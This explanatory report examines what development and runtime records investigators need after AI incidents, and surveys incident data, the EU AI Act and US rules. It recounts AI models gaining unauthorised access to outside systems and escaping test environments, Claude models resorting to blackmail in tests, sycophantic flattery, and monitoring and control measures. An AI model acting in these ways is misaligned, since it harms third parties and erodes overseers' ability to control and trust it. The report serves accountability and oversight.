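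Nobody outside Anthropic had noticed the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it from the company and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The name and contact fields were blank, so the police could hardly have traced it on their own. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the event. It notified the police on 7 October, according to a police statement cited in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, or on 8 October, according to Anthropic. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

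Anthropic found the tip because it had stored transcripts, which are runtime logs of a model's instructions, outputs and actions during a test. It had started reviewing these in July for something more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and it was connected to the open internet.

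The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while preparing files for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

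If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after two months, it would have lost the evidence of the police tip. Even six months would have been too short for the January incident. The gap in the first search also shows that a developer can have the right records without knowing which are relevant. An index of which tests had internet access, and when, would have helped, but only if it recorded the actual connections, because the official setup was wrong.

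Stored transcripts also let Anthropic test whether Claude attacked real systems only because it believed they were simulated. Researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A mistaken belief about the setting therefore can't be the whole explanation. Without the original transcript, the researchers would have had to invent a similar situation, and any differences could have affected the result.

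The transcripts also helped with prevention. Anthropic built a tool to block unwanted actions, and in testing it stopped every case in the company's October report. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that Anthropic ran over transcripts of recent tests. The monitors found that models had taken advantage of several faults in how test environments were set up, but had not compromised outside systems by doing so. These were near misses that Anthropic would probably not have heard about from anyone else.

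Still, a transcript records what a model did, not how training made it likely to do so. To explain Claude's persistence, an investigator would want to know which tasks Anthropic had rewarded the model for completing, and whether it ever got a good score for stopping. Anthropic is now scanning the reinforcement learning environments in which Claude has internet access, which might answer some of these questions. In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) points out another limit of the evidence. Anthropic investigated itself, and did not say in its October report how many cases it found or how many transcripts it searched. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether such behaviour is common or very rare.

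### Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, said in a statement on X that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

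It is debatable whether an edit like this counts as a development decision. The model had been on the market for months and its parameters did not change, so on a strict reading the cause arose after deployment, and restoring the old text was enough to remove it. But the edit came from inside the provider and changed the bot's behaviour for everyone who used it, as a new model version would. The people affected could not tell a prompt edit from a new model version, and only xAI had the history of the prompt.

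OpenAI also edited the prompt in response to the sycophancy problem. Between Sunday night and the end of the rollback, some users had the faulty model with a corrected prompt. An investigator trying to reproduce a harmful conversation from that Monday would need to know both the model version and the prompt in use at that hour, because the same model behaved differently with a different prompt.

It makes sense, then, to treat a provider's edits to prompts, safety filters and other settings that affect all users as development decisions in record-keeping. But a count of incidents whose causes predate deployment should exclude Grok's case. Otherwise the first premise would be true almost by definition, because nearly anything a provider does could count as development. Edits by deployers are different. If the hospital in the earlier example raised its cut-off score from 50 to 60, that would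 be the hospital's decision, and the software firm might never hear of it.

### The change, the reason and the approval

An investigator may want to know what a developer changed, why, and who approved the change. Each question requires different evidence, so answering one may not answer the others.

Version control software often already records when each edit was made and from which account. In its statement, xAI gave the time of the Grok edit almost to the minute, but did not name the person responsible, quote the instruction or explain what the person was trying to achieve. The account that made an edit may also belong to an automated program, or to someone who was only carrying out a colleague's decision.

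The reason for a change is easy to lose, and people tend to remember it to fit what happened later. The testers' remark that something felt off about the GPT-4o update looked like a warning after the update failed, but it may have looked like a matter of taste on the day of the decision. A dated decision record would show how strongly the testers put it and how the people in charge interpreted it. It would also help distinguish a company that took a known risk from one that missed it, a distinction that may matter more to a court than the technical cause.

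The remedy for an incident depends on how the decision behind it was approved. The GPT-4o update went through OpenAI's normal release process, and the people running that process decided to go ahead, so the process itself needed changing. OpenAI has since said that it will explicitly approve a model's behaviour at each launch and will block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good. At xAI, by its own account, someone bypassed an existing review process, so the company needed a technical barrier. In the Gemini run, the penalty reached the reasoning by accident, and there may have been no decision to approve. If so, there would be no sign-off to find, and investigators would instead need a record of how the scoring system was configured.

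Omissions are the hardest to document. Anthropic's instructions left out forms, and OpenAI's release tests left out sycophancy. A change log has no entry for a rule or test that nobody wrote, and a decision record can capture an omission only if someone considered the missing item and rejected it. Otherwise, an investigator has to infer the omission from a complete list of the instructions or tests in force at the time. Developers therefore need to keep the full list for each date as well as the edits to it.

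### Causes that stay uncertain

Even a developer with full records may not know why its model misbehaved. In tests in 2025, some Claude models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic has access to the training data, the training runs and the models themselves. Yet heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that in May 2026 the company still wrote only that "we believe" the original cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. By then it had stopped the behaviour in its tests, where every model from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards got full marks. A duty to keep records may therefore seem less useful than expected, since Anthropic solved the problem without being sure of the cause and couldn't be sure of it even with all the evidence.

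The objection is right about causes spread across a huge body of text. To confirm Anthropic's explanation, someone would have to find the relevant stories among trillions of words, remove them and train a large model again, which would be expensive even with complete records. A smaller model would cost less to retrain, but it might not behave the same way. For causes of this kind, the second and third premises need weaker wording, because records can help narrow down the possible causes but can't always identify a single one.

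Investigators have a better chance of finding the cause when it lies in a particular decision. Google's explanation for the silent shortcuts is more convincing than OpenAI's for the flattery, mainly because Google had a comparison run. Its staff needed two similar runs that differed in whether the scoring system could see the reasoning, and the stored output of both, but they didn't need a theory of how the model represents cheating. OpenAI could in principle test the thumbs-up signal the same way by training the model again without it, and an investigator who had the training settings and the starting checkpoint could ask OpenAI to do so.

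Investigators also don't always need to know the complete cause. OpenAI could withdraw the April update while it was still unsure which part had caused the problem. But when a company says that the cause is uncertain, outsiders without access to any records can't tell whether nobody could answer the question or the company would prefer to leave it open.

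## How often incidents begin before deployment

LAION-5B and the GPT-4o update show that a fault can enter a system before release, but a few well-known cases aren't enough to estimate how often this happens. Any estimate also depends on what counts as the beginning of an incident. Most incidents have several causes, and a researcher could date an incident from the earliest, the most important, or the easiest to fix.

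In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of incidents involving children, describes the case. The earliest cause was presumably how the developer trained or tested the detector, so the incident began before deployment if we date it by its earliest cause. The easiest thing to fix was the school's procedure, which by this account did not require anyone to confirm an alert before an armed response. People could disagree about which cause was most important. Jiao and colleagues call the model's error ordinary and blame the procedure for the severity, but someone who thinks a weapons detector should recognise a bag of chips could reasonably blame the developer.

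Several published counts use yet another rule and record the cause closest to the harm. This favours causes that arise late.

### Failure causes in the AI Incident Database

AIID editors label the technical causes of incidents using a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) explains how annotators can suggest a cause when they know little about the system. Annotators start with the system's purpose, which news reports nearly always give. They then look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, and use these and their own expertise to infer the likely technology and failure.

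A first batch of 41 incidents made up 12.4% of the database at the time. Of the labels given to these incidents, 48.68% were known and 51.32% were potential. These figures include labels for the system's purpose, so the known share was probably lower for failure causes alone. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page now lists the five most common known failures and the five most common potential failures.

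| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalisation failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

Outsiders can observe most of the failures in the "known" column, such as generalisation failure, where a model does badly on inputs unlike those it trained on. A limited dataset is harder to see from outside. It is the most common potential failure but is not among the five most common known ones.

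The labels are therefore circular evidence of how often incidents begin before deployment. An annotator usually needs development records to be sure of a fault in the data, and public reports rarely include any. If few known labels point to the training data, either few incidents began there or outsiders couldn't tell. The labels can also overstate how often data is at fault, because annotators consult past labels for similar systems, and one early guess about biased data can spread to later cases. The lack of records therefore doesn't justify assuming that causes in development are common.

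Many incidents also have no label. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of AIID's taxonomies to the whole database. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) used a snapshot of 1,365 incidents, and the most common known failure would account for only 5% of them.

### When the harm occurs and when its cause arises

The March 2026 version of the MIT *AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It classifies 62% as post-deployment and 13% as pre-deployment, while the other 25% span both phases or have no clear timing. The repository collects risks that people have written about and does not record how likely they are, so a risk that appeared in ten papers could count ten times even if it had never caused any harm.

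The same categories have since been applied to real incidents, and the split is much more lopsided. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 958 incidents as post-deployment, 22 as pre-deployment and 8 as other, so about 2% are pre-deployment. A language model assigned the labels. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview*, the model's labels match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' labels match each other, so labelling errors probably don't explain the low figure.

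A better explanation for the low pre-deployment count is that "timing" means the stage at which a risk "is presented as occurring". In the invented hospital case, the tool rejected nurses after deployment, so the incident would probably count as post-deployment even though the fault came from the training set. The same classifier attributed 253 incidents to a lack of capability or robustness. A model that lacks a capability in use usually lacked it at release, yet only 22 incidents of any kind count as pre-deployment.

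Other schemes define the stage more clearly. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, records the model's stage when the incident occurred. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) includes the stage at which a failure entered the system, the stage that the first premise concerns.

### Counts that look for causes

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, labelled 499 publicly reported incidents by hand according to the causes closest to the harm. An incident could have more than one label. They found failures of design in 112 incidents, of development and evaluation in 118, of release in 9 and of use in 301. At most 230 incidents (46%) therefore involved a failure of design or development. If every incident has at least one label, the minimum is 189 (38%), because release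 and use failures account for no more than 310.

This range depends on how Li and colleagues define their categories. Of the design failures, 86 concern how developers collected or used data, for instance without people's consent. In some of these cases, the collection itself was the harm, with no faulty output involved. Another 56 incidents involve hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. Li and colleagues always count hallucination as a development failure, even if no one has traced it to a particular choice. When AI-generated falsehoods ended up in court, they also blamed the user for not checking the output, and considered both failures necessary for the harm. They warn that public reports may understate problems in design and development, perhaps partly because companies don't have to disclose them.

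Jiao and colleagues assigned a single cause to each of their 1,331 incidents: the way people or organisations deployed a system (779), misuse (297), the model's behaviour (196, or 15%) or the handling of private data (59). But the deployment group includes 146 cases of overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design, such as a companion chatbot that encourages a child's emotional dependence. Developers often make such design choices before release, and moving these cases into the model group would raise its share to 26%. The two annotators' agreement on causes, measured before they settled their differences, was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which by convention is just enough for tentative conclusions.

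*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. The researchers asked workers which traits, such as being practical rather than imaginative, they would want in an AI system for particular tasks. They then had a language model read news reports of workplace incidents in AIID and judge whether the system had the opposite trait, and whether the incident would still have happened without that trait. By this test, a mismatch between the system and workers' needs caused 83% of the incidents.

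The study attributes 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, because the developers it surveyed preferred the trait that workers didn't want. But a survey of 197 developers can't establish what the people who built these particular systems decided, or why. The counterfactual judgements are also hard to trust, since they rest on news reports with little technical detail.

The 2% and the 83% both come from AIID data, but the 2% is based on when the harm occurred and the 83% on whether a system with other traits would have prevented it. Li and colleagues' range is the most useful for the first premise because they looked for causes and allowed more than one. Their range suggests that many reported incidents involving generative AI, though probably not most, have a cause in design or development.

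### Production incidents at Microsoft

Researchers with access to a company's internal records can learn more about what caused its incidents. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used data from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft's incident database, which includes engineers' discussions and explanations of what went wrong. To study root causes, they selected serious incidents with a detailed analysis on file and sorted them by hand.

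| Root cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% |
| Customers' use of the service | 14.1% |
| Operator error | 12.7% |

None of these categories covers training data or training decisions, partly because the study is about whether a service works. Only 14.5% of the incidents involved invalid output, and the rest were deployment failures or poor performance. A chatbot that gives fluent but biased advice might never appear in such a database. The researchers also selected incidents that had a detailed analysis, which favoured causes that engineers can find. Still, the results show that training isn't to blame for every strange answer, since faulty chips sometimes made the models produce gibberish.

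The study also shows that the easiest fix can be very different from the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. They were under pressure to restore service and often found it quicker to go back to an earlier version or improvise. The bugs are arguably development causes, because programmers often introduced them before the service went live, but ordinary version control would record them and a data manifest would add nothing.

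This study also found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues point out that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a similar problem in a small set of public cases, where 19 of 36 incidents set off no alert. Neither figure shows that runtime logs lacked the evidence investigators needed, because a log can contain that evidence even if no monitor detected the problem at the time.

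### The case for relying on runtime logs

A sceptic could argue that runtime logs are enough for most investigations, because most harm comes from misuse, poor integration or infrastructure faults. The figures on misuse support this. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*, the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and tools for generating images, voices and video now account for about half of all reported incidents. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of their 499 incidents, more than any other failure. If a fraudster clones an executive's voice, investigators need to know which account requested the recording and when, but they don't need the model's training data.

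Many technical failures also arise where components meet. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examined 150 production incidents in systems with at least two AI components. Only 31 were failures in generating the output. The others arose in retrieving documents (38), using tools (29), coordinating steps (28) and connecting components (24). Typical examples are a slow service that makes others time out and a program that retries the same step forever. A log of the messages between components would often reveal such faults. These faults and Microsoft's infrastructure and configuration problems are good reasons to improve runtime logs before asking developers to keep years of training records.

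The sceptic is probably right about most reported incidents, but runtime logs don't cover all misuse. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make fake nude images, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. Anyone can run an open model on their own computer, and then the provider has no log of the request. The provider's development records might still help explain why the model could produce such images.

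The count also depends on how an incident is defined. One training fault can affect every customer who uses the model, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The hospital's scoring tool could add one case to a database, or thousands, or none if nobody noticed the pattern, whereas voice-cloning fraud is much easier to notice. So the sceptic's figures show that runtime logs are necessary, but they can't show that those logs leave little harm unexplained.

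### What a fair count would require

A fair count would start with a random sample of incidents and complaints from providers and deployers, rather than news reports. Reviewers would need the development records for every case in the sample, including those that look like misuse. If they examined these records only when they suspected the training data, they would miss causes that nobody suspected.

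For each cause, reviewers would separately record when it entered the system and when the harm occurred, and ask whether the harm would have happened without it. They could then report how many incidents had their earliest cause, main cause or easiest fix in development. At least two people should judge each case independently. The Microsoft study shows that a company's records can be used for this kind of analysis, though a fair count would need to include biased and harmful answers as well as outages. Turri suggests linking incident reports to government registries of AI systems, which would help reviewers trace a system's history across organisations.

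Reviewers should also report the cases they can't resolve. Suppose they examine 200 incidents, find a necessary cause before deployment in 50, rule one out in 90 and can't tell in the other 60. The share of sampled incidents with such a cause is then between 25% and 55%, depending on the unresolved cases. Better development records would narrow that range, so developers would have to start keeping them before anyone could measure how often investigators need them.

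## What laws and standards now require developers to record

Some providers will soon have to keep development records by law. The EU AI Act sets the most extensive requirements, with separate rules for records of how a system behaves and records of how it was built.

Providers of "high-risk" systems have the heaviest duties. These systems include AI for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The July 2026 amendment delayed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and moved those for products to 2 August 2028. The duties generally don't apply to a system already on sale by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. The firm in the hospital example could therefore sell version 4.2 throughout 2026 and most of 2027 without breaching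 the high-risk rules below.

### Event logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". The purposes listed after that phrase mostly concern a system in use, though the phrase itself might seem to include training. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor operation. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, also describes the duty as covering events during operation.

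The Act specifies the contents of a log for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The log must record at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, including recruitment tools, the provider works out which events are relevant.

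Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. If the hospital's tool rejected a nurse on 3 March, both the firm and the hospital could probably delete the entry in early September. A nurse who spent the summer applying elsewhere before she suspected a pattern would be too late. Because Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control, a provider whose software runs on the customer's servers may have none to keep.

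### Documentation of how a system was built

Development records come under a different duty. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write technical documentation, and Annex IV of the Act lists what goes into it:

- the steps in development, including any use of other companies' pre-trained models
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise
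- the training data's origin, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how it labelled and cleaned it
- the tests, with logs and with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- relevant changes to the system over its life cycle.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, whereas runtime logs must be kept for at least six months.

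These documents would be a real improvement for the hospital's investigator. The section on data cleaning should mention that a script removed incomplete CVs, and a signed test report might contain the poor scores for returning nurses. But the Annex mostly requires descriptions. The firm could accurately describe its cleaning method in one sentence without recording how many CVs the script removed or whose they were. It would also have to explain its main design choices, but a decision to release the product on schedule despite a bad test result does not clearly count as one.

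Neither Annex IV nor Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the training data itself. Authorities can ask to see training data in some circumstances, but a provider can show them only the data it still has.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market. The provider must still document how it built a product that it later sells, but it has no duty to document an experiment that never led to a product. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning affected a small run outside any production model. A company could lawfully have thrown away the kind of record used in the comparison that explained the effect.

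### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models that can do many different tasks, such as GPT-4o. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Annex XI requires providers to document how the model was designed and trained, including the main choices and the reasons for them, and the type, origin, selection and filtering of the data. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", its provider must also describe its evaluations, any adversarial testing and how it was fine-tuned. Providers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so developers of many models that people run on their own computers don't have to write it.

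Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-source. In the official template, the provider names large public datasets, describes other sources and lists the web domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10% by volume. A newspaper could learn from this summary that a developer had scraped its website, but the summary would be much less useful for finding 250 poisoned documents on an obscure site, or a thousand abuse images scattered across 5.8 billion links.

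The Act sets no retention period for the public summary. It sets one for the Annex XI documentation only for providers based outside the EU, whose authorised representatives in the EU must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of this gap for companies that have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance with the Act some other way. Signatories keep old versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model's release, and keep information from serious incidents for at least five years. Those whose models pose systemic risk also record the "key decisions" in assessing and reducing that risk, and why they chose certain methods.

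That last commitment comes closer to a decision record than anything in the Act itself, but it covers a narrow set of risks, which METR (2026) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer considering whether its chatbot had become too flattering would have to record the decision only if it saw flattery as a possible form of manipulation, whereas OpenAI's testers thought they had noticed a problem of tone.

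### Reports after an incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has failed. The provider must then investigate. If the investigation involves altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first.

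This rule is the closest the Act comes to a preservation duty, which is an obligation to stop deleting relevant records once an incident is known or suspected. The European Commission's draft guidance usefully extends the rule by treating the overwriting of a training set as an alteration. But the provider only has to inform the authorities and doesn't need to wait for their permission, and the rule can't restore anything the provider deleted before the incident. Because Article 73 depends on the high-risk classification, it should in practice take effect only on the postponed dates.

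Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the case to the AI Office and the public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with recent assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events, though its full title ends with the caveat "If We're Lucky". The Act may not cover every such case, because its definition of a serious incident requires particular kinds of serious harm, and a model could break into another company's servers without causing any.

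### Technical standards

Laws like the AI Act leave engineering detail to standards bodies. If the European Commission formally recognises a standard, providers who follow it can presume they meet the matching part of the Act. The standard is voluntary, but most companies would rather follow it than show compliance another way, so its contents can matter as much as the law's.

Two standards deal with logging. EN 18229-1, a European standard that was in draft when VDE described it in December 2025, covers how to implement logs and identify the events worth recording. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard devoted to AI logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists ISO/IEC 24970 at the final-draft stage, the last before publication.

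According to VDE's clause-by-clause account of ISO/IEC 24970, three things trigger a log entry: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries include error codes, time stamps, the component involved, and any retries or fallback steps. The standard prescribes no fixed format or general retention period, and providers store long term only the logs they need for legal or regulatory purposes. Providers therefore still have to rely on the six-month period in the Act to decide how long to keep their logs.

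Training is covered mostly indirectly. Log entries should link to the system's design decisions and data flows, which would help an investigator a great deal if those were also recorded. But none of the triggers VDE describes covers starting a training run, changing a filter or adjusting a reward. There are safeguards for systems that keep learning in use, the one case where operation and training overlap.

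ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers training as well as use. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and independent auditors can certify that a company follows it. Its controls include documenting the design, recording where data came from and setting criteria for preparing it. The organisation decides which phases of the life cycle its event logs cover, with use as the minimum. It can also leave out a control if it justifies the omission. Two certified companies could therefore keep very different records, and an investigator would learn little from a certificate about what a company had stored.

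### State laws in the United States

The US has no federal law of this kind, but three states have passed similar laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to the state (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework describing their safety standards.

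LaRoche argues that these laws have a forensic gap, because they require developers to report an incident but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. SB 53 would not stop it from sending a short, accurate report on day 15 and deleting the relevant training records on day 16. Other laws, such as those against obstructing an investigation, might prohibit the deletion, but they generally apply only once someone has started or can foresee an investigation or lawsuit. By then, the records from two years earlier may already be gone.

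The gap also weakens the reporting duty. Anthropic found its false police tip 72 days after the event, in transcripts that these laws did not require it to keep. The tip was probably too minor to be reportable under any of them, but a developer that deletes such transcripts after a month will discover, and therefore report, fewer incidents.

The few retention rules in or related to these laws do little to close the gap. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and other sensitive material from the documents it publishes, and requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule preserves the full text of a safety framework or transparency report, but doesn't cover the data and test results the developer based it on.

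A stronger argument against LaRoche is that developers can bind themselves. METR points out that the commitments in a published framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 and similar penalties in the other states. A developer that promised in its framework to keep every training checkpoint for five years would have to do so, but no state requires that promise, and the threat of a fine is a good reason not to make it.

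Illinois adds an annual independent audit for large developers, starting in 2028. KPMG (2026) describes these as compliance audits, and an auditor will need documents that show how the developer applied its framework. That should encourage better records of safety procedures, but it may do little for records of data sourcing unless the framework covers them. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, since it requires disclosure and leaves others to judge what is disclosed. But the Illinois law lacks equivalents to the securities law requirements that public companies keep accurate books behind their disclosures and that their auditors keep working papers for seven years.

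New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests for as long as a model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. Later amendments brought the act into line with California's and dropped this requirement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar general pattern, in which the most demanding state bills have failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" have become law.

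California and New York also let a federal rule substitute for their own reporting duties. According to the statute text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, California may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are equivalent or stricter. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the same test in New York. Both tests compare reporting standards, so a federal substitute could qualify without requiring anyone to preserve evidence.

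None of the three laws would help the rejected nurse, because they cover only models trained with far more computing power than a CV-scoring tool would need.

### What federal agencies mean by "super intelligence"

Federal guidance from late 2026 uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September, directs agencies to make this change in official communications. The standards agency NIST edited its general page on AI the next day, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is that page under its new title.

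A Justice Department memo ties the official term "super intelligence" to the technologies in the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. This is much broader than the meaning of "superintelligence" in most writing about AI, which is a system far more capable than any human. The hospital's scoring tool would be super intelligence under the memo's definition. Some documents then narrow the scope for their own purposes, so the term alone doesn't show which systems they cover.

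### The October 2026 guidance

Over the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

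The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The agencies place it in the "respond" stage, after preparation and detection, but several of the earlier practices affect what evidence exists by then. Agents should reach the network only through a monitored gateway, which would record their actual connections. Anthropic could have used such a record when its first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Organisations should also define severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance, and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems.

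The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that an agent can't leave notes or programs behind for a later run. But wiping a machine also erases evidence of what the agent did on it, so the developer would have to copy the logs elsewhere first.

The guidance covers what agents do during training much more than what training does to them. It defines an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, so biased scoring by a tool that works as its operator intended wouldn't count. The agencies also classify actions that result from an intentional backdoor as instructed, and so don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. This is reasonable for guidance about agents that exceed their instructions, but it mostly excludes poisoned training data, which is one of the clearest reasons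 to keep a data manifest.

NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages all organisations that use SI to adopt the practices but does not require them to. The volume of data is another difficulty. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. This volume is less of a problem for an investigator examining one known event than for a monitor trying to notice every event as it happens.

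### NIST's workshop report

NIST is still planning its broader guidance. Its Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, covers a workshop on 14 May with more than 400 participants. According to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin about the report, future work includes an update to the agency's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, resources to help model developers prepare, and activities on monitoring and evidence collection. NIST also intends to clarify which duties fall on developers, deployers and users.

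One abstract in the workshop's programme of speakers (NIST, 2026) recommends that incident responders inventory their models and training data, and arrange in advance to collect prompt logs and measurements of how a model normally behaves. Amazon Web Services (2026), in slides on NIST's website, reports that its customers lack an AI-specific evidence trail, including the history of model versions and of who had access to training data. The slides add that if nobody collected the evidence before the incident, "it does not exist". Amazon sells cloud services that store such records, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its customers' experience fits the cases in earlier sections.

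Slides from NIST propose two initial lines of work. The first would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems. The second would cover misuse and malfunction, especially where they affect national security and public safety. A faulty hiring tool could in principle fall under the second, but it is unlikely to be a top priority.

### The Justice Department memo

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo on how federal prosecutors should assess a company's controls on its use of AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors are to ask whether the records "permit a reliable account" of what the system did and how people were involved, including their instructions to it, their decisions and any warnings. Prosecutors should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's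 actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

The memo creates no new legal duty and requires no particular test or method of record-keeping. Poor records alone are not an offence, but prosecutors already consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges. The memo adds to the guidance they use, so a general counsel who reads it will probably want better logs.

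Its most specific example is a company's choice of zero data retention, which leaves the AI provider with no prompts or outputs to hand over. Prosecutors are to ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. Many companies choose zero data retention to protect personal or confidential data, and Robinson suggests watching how prosecutors treat choices made for privacy reasons. Protecting data doesn't always conflict with keeping evidence, since a bank could use zero data retention and still keep its own copy of every prompt.

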